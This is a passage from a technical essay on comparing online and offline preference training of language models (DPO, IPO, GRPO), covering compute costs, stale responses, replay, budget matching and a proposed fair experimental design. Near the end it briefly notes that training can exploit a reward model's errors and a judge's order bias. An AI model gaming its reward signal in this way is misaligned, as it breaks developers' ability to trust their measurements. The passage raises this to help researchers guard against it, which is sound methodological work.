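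GRPO uses more compute than DPO in this example because it trains on all eight responses. Training alone takes 48,000N, and the total is 80,000N without a KL penalty. Replacing the reward model with a simple answer checker cuts the total to 64,000N. Lanchantin and colleagues add that DPO needs less GPU memory in the training step because it handles only a pair of responses.

### Operations and GPU time

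Generation accounts for a third of the operations in the DPO example but usually for well over half of the measured time. Arnal, Cabannes and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay*, estimate that generating a batch with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model takes 5.28 times as much GPU time as training on it. Based on operation counts alone, it would take only a third as much, since generating a token takes 2N operations and training on it takes 6N. Each operation in generation therefore took about 16 times as long as one in training.

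If the same factor applied to the ten DPO runs, sharing a dataset would cut GPU time to about a seventh instead of a third. The saving could be even larger because offline generation can keep its batches full. Training updates don't depend on each batch finishing, so a long response delays only the end of the job. End-to-end comparisons also show large differences in GPU time, though the differences have several causes. For instance, Li's online SGRPO run used at least six times as much GPU time as the DPO variants.

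The operation counts leave out reading the prompt, the extra attention computation for long responses, and the time to copy new weights to the generator. They also hold only if every prompt produces a usable pair. In the Meta mathematics experiments, roughly half of the prompts in each batch did not, because all their attempts got the same score. At that rate, generation takes 32,000N operations per usable pair instead of 16,000N. An offline project can discard such prompts once and reuse the rest, although some of the discarded prompts would have become useful as the policy improved.

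Tuning and evaluation require additional compute in both regimes. The *Olmo 3* (2025) team used 10% to 20% of its compute budget for evaluation alone while developing the training recipe for the 7-billion-parameter model.

### How many responses to sample

Generation compute rises in proportion to the number of responses per prompt, but the benefits level off. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained with GRPO, accuracy on Math500 was 55.7% with four responses per prompt, 58.1% with eight and 57.6% with twelve. Going from eight to twelve therefore took 50% more generation compute without any visible gain.

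*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared sampling 5 and 64 responses per prompt. Using 64 led to faster learning per training step, but using 5 reached comparable accuracy with a fraction of the compute. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, found that the best number of responses per prompt increases with the sampling budget and then levels off. This held for three base models, in experiments that used about 120,000 GPU-hours.

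The best number of samples per problem also depends on how hard the problems are. If a policy solves a problem 1% of the time, eight attempts have an 8% chance of including a correct one, and 64 attempts have a 47% chance. Extra samples can therefore be worth generating for hard problems. Cheng and colleagues found that on easy problems, extra samples mainly made the policy more consistent.

In online DPO, sampling more responses per prompt can also widen the reward gap between the best and worst responses. When Noukhovitch and colleagues generated four summaries per post instead of two, this gap roughly doubled, and training needed only half as many updates to reach the same win rate. The drawback was that the policy also moved further from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence.

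### Speeding up generation without changing the data

In speculative decoding, a method that needs little compute drafts several tokens, and the policy checks them in parallel. If the policy accepts four drafted tokens and adds one of its own, a single reading of the parameters yields five tokens instead of one. The standard procedure leaves the distribution of responses unchanged, so training remains fully online. *Beat the long tail* (2025) argues that speculative decoding suits RL because there is spare capacity once the short responses have finished. In its test set-up, the number of responses still in progress fell sharply after about 100 tokens.

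The drafts can come from earlier responses to the same prompt. *SRT* found that these often resemble the new responses, and *Beat the long tail* found that those from recent passes through the data resemble them most. This also reuses old responses, but only to speed up sampling, and they never enter the loss.

Another approach overlaps generation and training within a batch. In *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025), the trainer processes finished responses while the generator produces the rest, and every response comes from the current policy. Semi-online training allows more overlap. With s = 100 and 64 prompts per update, the same model answers 6,400 prompts, all of which can be processed in parallel. Lanchantin and colleagues expect the speed-up to grow with s, but they did not measure it.

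### Asynchronous training

Asynchronous training goes further by running the generator and the trainer continuously on separate GPUs. While the trainer updates the policy on one batch, the generator produces the next, so the policy always trains on responses from a slightly older version of itself.

In 2024, Noukhovitch and colleagues ran an early test of asynchronous preference training, using responses that were one step old. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model as a chatbot with online DPO. The synchronous and asynchronous versions both won 57.2% of comparisons with human-written responses, but the asynchronous version reduced the recorded compute time from 230 to 142. In a test on school mathematics, it reduced the time from 218 to 129 minutes, with an accuracy of 52.6%, compared with 52.2% for the synchronous version. Both asynchronous runs took about 40% less time, though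 the paper describes them as 38% and 68% faster because it uses different baselines for the two figures.

If generation and training each take as long as before, overlapping them can save at most half of the total time, and only if they are equally long. If generation takes 70% of the time, the most that overlapping can save is 30%. Larger savings require moving GPUs from training to generation. Arnal and colleagues estimate that a group of eight GPUs would be balanced with roughly seven generating and one training.

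Recent systems also replace each finished response with a new request, which keeps the generator busy until the batch ends. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) does this and updates the generator's weights while responses are in progress. The generator pauses, loads the new weights and continues, so one response may contain text from several versions of the policy. Such a run can't be described by a single synchronisation interval. *APRIL* (2025) handles long responses with partial rollouts, which stop before they are complete and resume in a later step.

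GRPO complicates asynchronous training because it scores each response against its group. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an update has to wait until the whole group is complete, and the responses that finished first become more stale while they wait. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) therefore measures staleness from generation separately from staleness from the queue.

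### How old responses can be

Noukhovitch and colleagues tested how training on older responses affects learning by generating enough responses for up to 64 updates at a time (s = 64). PPO did about equally well with s = 1 and s = 2 but got worse as s increased further. Online DPO tolerated old responses best of the methods tested and was the only one that still learned reasonably well at s = 64. Larger policies also tolerated old responses better, but larger reward models did not improve this tolerance.

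Plain GRPO seems less tolerant of old responses. *GAC* (2026) found that GRPO lost accuracy when responses were 16 updates old and collapsed at 32. *GAC*'s method, which controls how closely successive gradients align, scored 53.7% with Qwen3-8B when responses were 16 updates old, compared with 53.8% for synchronous GRPO.

The learning rate matters as much as the age. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied both while training Llama 3.2 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on mathematics. The table shows how many updates passed before the reward suddenly collapsed. The results were the same for both models:

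| Interval s | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on the interval multiplied by the learning rate. Runs were stable when this product was 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ or less and collapsed when it was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more. Further runs with the larger model were stable at 2.56 × 10⁻⁶. When a run collapsed, the timing depended only on the learning rate. A lower rate can therefore delay a collapse without preventing it, so an unstable setting may look safe in a short test.

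Most settings had only one run, and the timings are coarse because Song and colleagues could detect a collapse only at a refresh. At s = 32, for example, a collapse after 40 updates looks the same as one after 60. The exact limit also seems specific to their set-up. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, GRPO lost almost no accuracy at an interval of 64. Staying within the range that was stable in the Llama runs would have required a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁸ or less at that interval, far below the usual values. In Meta's semi-online DPO run in mathematics, with s = 100 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the product of interval and learning rate was about 30 times the level at which the Llama runs collapsed.

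The relationship between the refresh interval and the learning rate may apply more generally than the limit. If doubling the interval requires halving the learning rate, the policy may need about twice as many updates to change by the same amount. This could cancel much of the time saved by refreshing less often.

Old responses cause trouble partly because methods like GRPO reweight them by how probable the current policy finds them. Small differences add up quickly. If the current policy makes each token in a 1,000-token response 1% more probable than the old one did, the whole response becomes about 21,000 times as probable. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that a few heavily weighted responses can then dominate an update. They track this with the effective sample size, commonly calculated as

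(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If one response in a group of eight has a weight of 10 and the others have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is 17²/107, or about 2.7, so the group is about as informative as three equally weighted responses. Huang and colleagues lower the learning rate when the effective sample size falls, and report stable training on responses that are 128 updates old. *COPC* (2026), which also corrects the estimated advantages, reports that its gains persist when responses are 64 updates old and that it trains 1.7 times as fast as synchronous PPO.

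Comparing old and new responses within one run can be misleading because harder problems lead to longer responses, which are more likely to be unfinished when the weights change. In *DORA* (2026), 58.9% of fresh responses were correct, against 55.6% of those one version old, but the difference disappeared among problems of similar difficulty. A system that discards old responses may therefore be discarding many of its hardest problems. The comparison covers the quality of the responses and does not show how well a model trained on them performs.

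### Reusing responses in online training

Online runs can also save compute by reusing responses. The system keeps recent responses in a replay buffer, and the trainer draws from it. If an online DPO run with a frozen reference model uses each pair three times, the compute per use is 24,000N, the same as in three offline passes.

Arnal and colleagues tested this with five GPUs generating responses and three training. Each update used 43% as much compute as it did without a buffer. Over whole runs, they report reaching the same final accuracy with up to 40% less compute. That is a smaller saving than the 57% per update, as one would expect if the policy learns less from a response it has already seen. Their main comparison uses ten runs per setting, more than most studies of the gap between offline and online training.

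The effect of replay also depends on which old responses are reused. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2026) keeps every fresh response in the batch and adds stored ones that have large advantages and are below an age limit. This method beat both ordinary GRPO and simpler forms of replay on five mathematics benchmarks. *ReFlow* (2026) warns that replay alone does not guarantee better overall system performance, because it also changes the balance of work between the generator and the trainer.

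### Human labels, tools and slow environments

Some rewards take longer to obtain than the responses, and in those cases a faster generator helps little. Noukhovitch and colleagues mention human labels, reward models that reason before giving a score, and external tools such as proof checkers.

Meta's online chat run shows why people rarely label responses during training. Labelling its 48,000 pairs at one minute each would take 800 hours. Even with enough labellers to return every batch within an hour, the 1,500 updates of a synchronous run would take about nine weeks. Refreshing the responses every 500 updates would require the same amount of labelling, but in only three rounds. One fixed set of 1,000 pairs would take about 17 hours to label.

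Sampling for agents that use tools can involve long waits and high fees. At the rates in the *OffSeeker* test run, 1,500 updates would cost about $10,500 in search calls and take three to four and a half weeks. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest semi-online training for such agents because the model can keep learning while long attempts are in progress. But if an attempt takes 30 minutes and an update takes one, the attempt is about 30 updates old when it finishes, which is close to the age at which plain GRPO collapsed in *GAC*. Overlapping training with sampling also does not reduce the number of search calls, so cutting the fees requires fewer attempts or more use of each one.

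## What should be held equal in a comparison?

An online run and an offline run can't match in every respect. In Meta's chat experiments, the two runs had the same number of updates, but the online run may have used up to 48 times as many different pairs. Limiting it to 1,000 pairs, each used once, would have ended it after about 31 updates. Researchers therefore have to choose which budget to hold equal, and that choice can determine which regime performs better.

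| Budget held equal | Question it answers | Regime it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | How much does the policy learn per update? | Online, because sampling is free |
| Distinct responses | Do fresh responses help beyond their number? | Offline, if it can make extra passes |
| Human labels or reward-model queries | Which regime makes better use of scarce judgements? | Unclear with a learned reward model; probably online if every query brings new information |
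| KL divergence | How much does quality improve for a given distance from the reference model? | Online, because sampling is free |
| Arithmetic operations | How much does the policy learn from a given amount of calculation? | Online, compared with a budget in GPU-hours |
| GPU-hours | Which regime gives the better model for the same hardware bill? | Offline, especially if the data already exists |
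| Tuning trials | Which regime does better after the same number of attempts? | Whichever starts from better-tested settings |

### Updates and distinct responses

The number of updates is the easiest thing to hold equal, but the amount of data can still differ. When Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, four passes through a set of comparisons gave no better result than one. A single pass through four times as many comparisons, which takes the same number of updates as the four passes, gave a substantially better result. If policies behave similarly, an online run that wins after equal updates may win because it used more data, not because its data was fresher.

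If both runs use the same number of distinct responses, a difference in that number can't explain the result. DeepMind went further in its replay test and matched every response and label. In a less strict comparison, the offline run can train on its responses several times and so make more updates, which helps until the repetition does harm. The count also depends on whether it includes every response generated or only those used for training. Online DPO, for example, may generate eight responses to a prompt and train on two. Even when the counts are equal, one set of responses may be less varied than the other, because a policy's responses often become more alike as training continues.

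### Human labels and reward-model queries

In the DeepMind experiments, the extra labels in the online run added no new judgement to the pairs that the online and offline runs both started from, so there was little reason to limit their number. Limiting queries makes more sense when each one is slow or expensive, as with a human rater, a laboratory test or a long simulation.

Having few human labels doesn't clearly favour either online or offline training. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, which would leave an online run with almost no useful signal. But offline DPO also does worse when labels are scarce, and Shi and colleagues found that reward models learned better than DPO from few pairs.

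*How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (Kalisz, Simons et al., 2026) compared online and offline DPO with equal numbers of queries. The experiments used Boltz-2, a model that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence, and tested it on calmodulin, a protein of 144 amino acids. Each query returned a TM-score, which measures how well a predicted structure matches the known one on a scale from 0 to 1. Two structures that score above 0.5 share the same overall fold. The TM-score is quick to compute, so it served as a stand-in for simulations and laboratory tests that can take days.

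The offline version generated all structures at the start, scored them, and formed pairs from those above and below the median. It then trained on these pairs until convergence. The online version spread the same number of queries over several rounds and generated new structures from the current model in each round.

With 100 queries, the difference between the online and offline versions was negligible. With 500 it was substantial, and with 1,000 the online version reached an average TM-score of 0.708. The offline version stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at all three query counts. The paper describes these as averages over five seeds, but its table of computing resources lists only three offline runs and four online runs at 1,000 queries.

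The runs used the same number of queries but differed in other ways. Kalisz and colleagues reset the reference model every round only in the online version, which left that policy freer to move away from its starting point. At 1,000 queries, an offline run took almost 22 hours and an online run about an hour and a half. A budget in GPU-hours would have made the offline result look even worse, although such a budget usually favors offline training.

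Offline DPO may have worked badly here. Generating structures from the untrained model and keeping the best tenth gave an average score of about 0.60, better than offline DPO achieved at any budget. The researchers report that batch size and the number of samples per round could affect DPO's results at large budgets, but they did not study these settings separately. They compared the two regimes only on calmodulin, so the gap may not widen in the same way for other proteins, let alone for language models.

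### KL divergence

Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence because online training needs sampling and an extra preference model, and they wanted a common measure of how much optimisation each policy had undergone. They set compute aside and followed Gao and colleagues, who had used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and measured true quality as policies moved away from their starting point. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the improvement in quality followed two formulas:

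Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The constants α and β differ between the two formulas and depend on the reward model and its data. This β is not the KL penalty. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. Comparing policies at the same d avoids comparing one near its peak with another far past its peak.

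Later papers measure optimisation in the same way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits win rates for methods such as DPO, with half the error of a quadratic curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) expresses optimisation effort as a KL budget.

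But equal distance is not equal expense. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the original policy is

log n − (n − 1)/n

which is about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats for n = 60,000. The distance grows by about 70%, while the number of responses to generate and score grows 60-fold. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of updates, so twice the training takes the policy about four times as far. The settings matter too. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that a run with a higher KL penalty may need more updates to reach the same divergence.

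Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different optimisation methods. A policy can move a long way in directions that don't affect reward, or change its behaviour a lot with a small move in the right direction. The warning probably applies to online and offline IPO too. Although they share a loss and could be considered a single method, they train on different responses and can move in different directions.

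Tang and colleagues' results therefore show that online training gained more quality per unit of distance. That is useful to a developer who wants to keep a model close to its original behaviour, but it doesn't show which regime uses fewer resources. This objection applies less to their finding about peak performance, because the best online policies beat the best offline ones at any distance.

### Operations, GPU-hours and existing data

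Counts of arithmetic operations don't depend on the hardware, which makes them easy to compare across studies. However, they understate the hardware time that online training needs, because generation uses the hardware less efficiently.

GPU-hours reflect the financial cost of training more closely than operation counts do, but they depend on the software. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) compared an online system that alternated between generation and training with one that ran both continuously. Both approached a similar level of performance, but the continuous system needed less compute because its GPUs spent less time idle. A study that used the alternating system would have made online training look worse without any change in how the policy learns. Reporting both operation counts and GPU-hours would show how much of a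 result comes from the software.

Both measures require deciding whether to count the generation of data that already exists. In the earlier DPO example, one pass uses the same compute in both regimes if generating the offline responses is counted. If it isn't counted, the offline run can cover three times as many prompts with the same compute.

How much of the data's cost to count should depend on the purpose of the comparison. A comparison meant to support a general claim about offline and online training should include the full cost, as Kalisz and colleagues did with their queries. Otherwise the result depends on what data one team happens to have stored. A developer choosing what to do next should count only new spending, because the cost of an existing dataset is the same whichever regime they pick. If ten runs share a new dataset, each can be assigned a tenth of its cost, provided the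 team completes all ten.

The same rule has to cover the reward model. It would be unfair to count reward model training against the online run without counting the labelled pairs against the offline run, especially if the reward model learned from those pairs. Freely available data may also be less suitable, because it usually comes from other models.

### Tuning trials

A regime with more tuning trials has more chances to find good settings, but also more chances to score well by luck. Suppose two regimes are equally good, the settings make no difference, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of ten runs will, on average, be about 1.5 points above the true mean, so a regime with ten trials will appear about 1.5 points better than a regime with one.

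Giving online and offline training the same number of tuning trials doesn't make the comparison fully fair. An online trial usually takes more GPU time, so online training would get more compute for tuning. If GPU time is held equal instead, online training gets fewer trials. Trials from earlier work also count, such as those used to choose the fixed online settings that Tang and colleagues used.

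More compute can't always make up for poor settings. Khatri and colleagues found that the upper clipping limit in DAPO, a variant of GRPO, changed both the accuracy that training approached in the long run and how fast it got there. CISPO, a loss that limits the weight of each token in a different way, gave similar results with all three values they tried.

In online training, the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them can also assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. When Khatri and colleagues computed the model's last layer with higher numerical precision in both programs, the estimated ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. The change made little difference to the same model once their other improvements were in place. Offline DPO can avoid this mismatch by calculating all its probabilities in the training software. An online run without the fix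 might therefore lose to an offline run because of a numerical error.

### Spending equal compute well

Equal compute makes a comparison fair only if both methods are set up to use it well. Verma and Ravindran's GRPO runs probably were not, because their groups were very small.

In the *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng and colleagues worked out how to divide an online sampling budget. They counted it in rollouts:

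C = B · n · M

where B is the number of problems per batch, n the number of rollouts per problem and M the number of updates. With 32 problems per batch, a budget of about 1.05 million rollouts pays for 4,096 updates with eight rollouts per problem, or for only 64 updates with 512.

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on two sets of mathematics problems. The starting model solved each problem in the easy set in 30% to 60% of attempts, and each problem in the hard set in about 6% or fewer. The team tried 32 to 1,024 problems per batch and 8 to 2,048 rollouts per problem, leaving out combinations too large for the hardware. For each setting, they plotted the reward on held-out problems against the total number of rollouts used so far. They kept only the points where the reward reached a new high and fitted a smooth rising curve to them. The best setting for a given rollout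 budget is the one with the highest curve at that budget.

Before running this sweep, the team looked for settings that kept training stable at every batch size. They raised the learning rate with the square root of the total batch, from 10⁻⁶ at 1,024 rollouts to about 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ at 8,192. At large batch sizes, this worked better than keeping the rate constant or raising it in proportion to the batch. Penalties on KL divergence and on loss of entropy helped on easy problems but destabilised training on hard ones. If the team had kept all these settings fixed, they could have blamed the way they divided the budget for poor results caused by an unsuitable learning rate.

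The resulting advice is to choose n first, and to make it larger when the total budget is larger. With 32 problems per batch, the best n on the easy set rose to 512 as the budget grew and then levelled off, although the team tested values up to 2,048. It levelled off earlier on the hard set, where 512 rollouts gave worse final results than smaller numbers. The advice is then to pick the smallest B that trains stably, since B usually matters less, and to use the remaining budget for updates. On the easy set, varying n changed the reward by 9.2% and varying B changed it by only 1.9%, though on the hard set the figures were closer, at 3.1% and 2.2%.

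If the hardware fixes the total batch size, raising the number of problems per batch (B) means lowering the number of rollouts per problem (n). On easy problems, short runs did better with a larger B and long runs with a larger n. The pattern was irregular on hard problems. The best n also depended on the number of training problems. With 500 problems instead of 6,000, it stopped rising at 256, and using 512 led to overfitting.

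Khatri and colleagues found that the split between prompts and responses per prompt mattered less. They kept the total batch at 768 responses and varied the number per prompt from 8 to 32, which left their performance curves almost unchanged. The two studies are compatible, because Cheng and colleagues tested a much wider range of splits and much larger batches. An online run probably doesn't need the optimal split for the comparison to be fair, but it should avoid the extremes.

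Cheng and colleagues reached similar conclusions when they measured compute in tokens instead of rollouts, because response lengths were similar enough across their runs. Lengths may not be as similar between training regimes. Responses grew longer in Meta's online chat training, so the online run could have used more tokens than the offline one for the same number of rollouts.

The playbook covers only on-policy methods. For an offline run, a team must also choose how many responses to sample for each prompt, which pairs to keep and how many passes to make over the data. If the team uses the playbook to optimise the online run but does not optimise these offline choices, the comparison is unfair to offline training.

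### Curves and crossing points

Even with equal and well-spent compute, a comparison at a single budget can mislead. Suppose that a model scores 47 before training and that, after C units of compute, it scores

Offline: 47 + 7C/(C + 1)

Online: 47 + 13C/(C + 8)

These invented curves give the following scores:

| Compute C | Offline | Online | Online minus offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5 | 48.4 | −2.1 |
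| 4 | 52.6 | 51.3 | −1.3 |
| 8 | 53.2 | 53.5 | +0.3 |
| 16 | 53.6 | 55.7 | +2.1 |
| 64 | 53.9 | 58.6 | +4.7 |

On these curves, offline training scores higher until C is about 7.2, and online training scores higher after that. A team comparing them at C = 1 and a team comparing them at C = 16 will therefore reach opposite conclusions, even though both measured correctly. Reaching a score of 52 takes 2.5 units offline and 5 online. Reaching 55 takes 12.8 units online, while the offline score never passes 54.

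Both curves are special cases of a formula that Khatri and colleagues fitted to real online training runs:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / ( 1 + (C_mid/C)^B )

Here R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling the score approaches, and C_mid is the compute at which training reaches half of its possible gain. B now measures how steep the curve is. In the invented example, B is 1, the ceilings are 54 and 60, and the values of C_mid are 1 and 8.

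The team used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics. They measured accuracy on 1,000 held-out problems every 100 updates and fitted a curve to the results, usually leaving out the first 1,500 GPU-hours because early training was less regular. In their longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted accuracy over the next 50,000. They combined the settings that did best into a recipe called ScaleRL.

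Some of their real curves cross as the invented ones do. With a limit of about 14,000 tokens per response, the estimated halfway point was 2,542 GPU-hours and the ceiling was 61.0%. With about 32,000 tokens, the halfway point rose to 11,272 GPU-hours and the ceiling to 64.5%. The longer limit looked worse in short runs and better in long ones. All these runs were online, so they show that rankings can depend on the compute budget, but not that offline and online curves cross.

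Curves also show how much an uncertain cost affects the comparison. In the invented example, if offline data is free and offline training costs a third as much as assumed, the crossing point moves only from 7.2 to 8.6, because the offline curve is already nearly flat. If online training costs twice as much as assumed, the crossing point moves to 16.5. An error in the cost of online sampling would therefore matter more here than how the cost of existing data is counted.

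Crossing points are less certain than they may appear from the curves. Khatri and colleagues ran the same recipe three times and estimated an error of about 2 percentage points in the ceiling. If the online ceiling in the example were 58 or 62 instead of 60, the curves would cross at 11.3 or 5.1, respectively.

The predicted ceiling also depends on the formula used. When the team fitted a power law to their longest run from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, it predicted an eventual accuracy of 100%, but the run levelled off near 65%. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that the flat part of the curve usually appears late in training, after most runs with limited compute have ended. It also tests a simpler formula, in which the score rises with the logarithm of compute and has no ceiling. Both formulas fitted the observed scores very well. Their predictions were highly reliable up to twice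 the observed compute in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning. An almost perfect fit to a short run therefore can't establish a ceiling.

A model's true quality can also peak and then fall during preference training, which a saturating curve can't represent. One solution is to plot the quality of the best checkpoint so far, chosen on separate validation data, so that the curve never falls. The budget should then include evaluating the checkpoints, and the plot should still show where quality began to decline.

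A test of whether an offline ranking of methods holds online needs to give the competing methods equal budgets within each regime. If the online runs are much larger than the offline ones and the ranking reverses, the cause could be the larger budget rather than the change of regime, since Khatri and colleagues found that some methods that lead in short runs fall behind in long ones. Comparing the methods at several budgets in each regime would help separate the two explanations.

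## How would a fair test be run?

A small laboratory could test whether a single offline finding holds online. A suitable one comes from Li's runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on school mathematics, where IPO beat DPO offline by 3.2 points, averaged over three runs of each. Both losses can also be used online, but Li's runs don't show whether IPO would keep its lead there.

The design below tests this lead on mathematics problems, using an answer checker to label the responses. It would work for any two methods that can run in both regimes. In chat, a reward model replaces the checker, so the test needs some extra precautions.

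### The main runs

The laboratory trains DPO and IPO at four synchronisation intervals, s = ∞, 100, 10 and 1. Every run uses the same starting model, prompt pool and checker. The generator writes eight responses to each prompt, and one correct and one incorrect response, chosen at random, form a pair. With s = ∞, the starting model writes all the responses in advance, so the offline data doesn't come from another model.

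Each arm (a combination of method and data source) runs at three compute levels, because whether offline or online training does better may depend on the amount of compute. Suitable levels would be the GPU time that online training needs for 250, 1,000 and 4,000 updates of 64 pairs each. In much shorter runs, semi-online training with s = 100 would hardly differ from offline training. The laboratory should first measure how long an online update takes. At 30 GPU-seconds per update, the levels would be about 2, 8 and 33 GPU-hours. The offline arm gets the same GPU-hours, including the time to sample its responses, and can use them for more prompts or extra passes over the data.

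If the learning rate stays constant after a short warm-up, one online run gives results for all three levels, because its first 250 updates are the same as a complete 250-update run. The offline arm needs a separate run for each level, since the best number of passes may change with the budget.

The reference model should follow the same rule in every arm, which it did not in Meta's mathematics runs. The laboratory could refresh it every 100 updates regardless of s, after checking in a pilot that both regimes train stably on that schedule. The interval s would then affect only the generator.

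A new seed should change everything that would differ if another team repeated the run, including the order of the prompts and the sampled responses. In the offline arm, it should also produce a new stored dataset. If all the offline runs shared one dataset, their scores would vary too little, and the offline average would look more certain than it is. DPO and IPO can still share a dataset within each seed.

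A fair test would also check that changing the seed changes the run. Li found that a default setting in PyTorch, the training software, gave every run the same data order, so DPO scored exactly 51.18% with all three seeds. After Li fixed the problem, three new runs averaged 49.08%.

### Two control arms

Comparing s = ∞ with s = 1 shows whether there is a gap but not what causes it. Two more offline arms for each method help identify the cause.

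The first control arm trains on as many distinct responses as the online arm used, all generated by the starting model. It makes one pass through them, so it also makes the same number of updates. The response count should include only responses that enter training pairs, and the laboratory should separately report the total number it generated. If this arm outperforms the main offline arm, repeating data probably worsened the main arm's results.

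The second control arm is a shuffled replay of the online run's pairs, as in DeepMind's test. It keeps the responses and labels but changes when the policy trains on them.

Together, the arms divide the gap into three parts. These scores are invented:

| Arm | Score | Gain over the row above | Likely source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main offline arm | 50.0 | – | – |
| Offline, as many distinct responses as online | 51.0 | 1.0 | Less repetition |
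| Shuffled replay of the online data | 52.5 | 1.5 | Responses from later versions of the policy |
| Online | 55.0 | 2.5 | Responses that match the current policy |

Here, half of the 5-point gap comes from the timing of the responses. The first gain is the hardest to interpret because the two arms can also differ in the number of updates. The split describes only this method and budget; DeepMind's replay results, for example, differed between IPO and best-of-2.

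The laboratory should also replay one online run in its original order to check the software. The saved data should include the tokens as well as the text, because mismatched tokens made Tang and colleagues' replays diverge.

### Equal tuning

Every arm, including the controls, gets 16 tuning trials at the lowest compute level. The laboratory draws the settings for each trial at random from ranges fixed in advance, such as 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ for the learning rate and 0.01 to 1 for β, both on a logarithmic scale. Since every trial has the same GPU budget, the arms also use roughly equal compute for tuning.

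The best three settings for each arm then run at the middle level with new seeds, and the best of these goes into the final runs, again with new seeds. The reruns are needed because the best of 16 trials is partly lucky. They also give unstable settings more time to fail, since training can collapse late.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, suggest reporting how good the best setting is likely to be after n trials. From a set of random trials, they estimate this as

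E[best of n] = Σ v · ( F(v)ⁿ − F₋(v)ⁿ )

where the sum covers the different scores v, F(v) is the share of trials that scored v or less, and F₋(v) is the share that scored less than v. Suppose that four offline trials scored 52, 53, 54 and 55, and four online trials scored 40, 50, 56 and 60. The expected scores are then:

| Trials | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.5 | 51.5 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 55.6 |
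| 4 | 54.6 | 58.3 |

If a team can run only one trial, offline training looks better than online training, but being able to run two reverses the ranking. Dodge and colleagues found a similar reversal with text classifiers, where logistic regression was the better choice with fewer than 10 trials and a neural network was better with more.

In the last row, the online estimate is 58.3 even though the best of the four online trials scored 60, because the formula allows the same trial to be drawn more than once. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) shows that this estimate is biased and derives an unbiased one, which averages over sets of different trials. For n = 2, the unbiased estimate is 54.3 offline and 57.0 online. The correction is larger for the arm whose scores vary more.

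Even an unbiased estimate can mislead. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, compared two classifiers using different samples of 25 trials and reached contradictory conclusions about whether one ever beat the other. They show how to draw confidence bands around the curves. As a tentative rule, they call the evidence strong if the bands don't overlap over a substantial part of the curve, and fair if each band excludes the other method's estimate. Their worked example used 48 trials per model. With only 16, the bands will be wide, so the curves are more useful for spotting a poorly tuned arm than for choosing a winner.

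Equal numbers of trials do not guarantee fairness. The offline arm also has to tune its number of passes, so it has more to search with the same 16 trials. Previous experience may also have given one method better search ranges, and Dodge and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully account for this. Under their rule for unequal budgets, a win by the method with less tuning stands, because tuning it more would not change the conclusion, but a win by the method with more tuning may be due to the extra tuning.

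The laboratory should therefore publish the search ranges, the number of trials, the selection rule and every trial's score. In a sample of 50 language-processing papers from 2018, Dodge and colleagues found that only 8% gave the search ranges and only 10% gave the number of trials.

### Checkpoints and judges

Every arm should save checkpoints at the same fractions of its budget. The laboratory then picks each arm's best checkpoint on validation prompts and scores it once on the test prompts. Reporting the highest test score during training would favour arms whose scores fluctuate more.

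A comparison can mislead when the methods are scored differently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) re-examined a published comparison of game-playing agents in which a method called CURL appeared to beat one called DER. CURL's scores came from a procedure that took a maximum, while DER's were ordinary scores from the end of training. When the researchers scored DER the same way, it did far better than CURL's published result.

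Meta's chat experiments used the same reward model to label the training data and to pick the checkpoint. Selecting checkpoints this way would favour those that exploit the model's errors most. It would be safer to use a different model for each of these steps and a third to judge the final responses. People should also check a sample of the final judgements, because the three models can share biases.

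Judges that compare two responses can also favour whichever comes first. Tang and colleagues randomised the order when training their preference models, but some bias remained, and online training easily exploited it. They solved this by scoring each pair in both orders and using the difference. The laboratory should do the same for both the labels and the final comparisons.

### Length, format and test prompts

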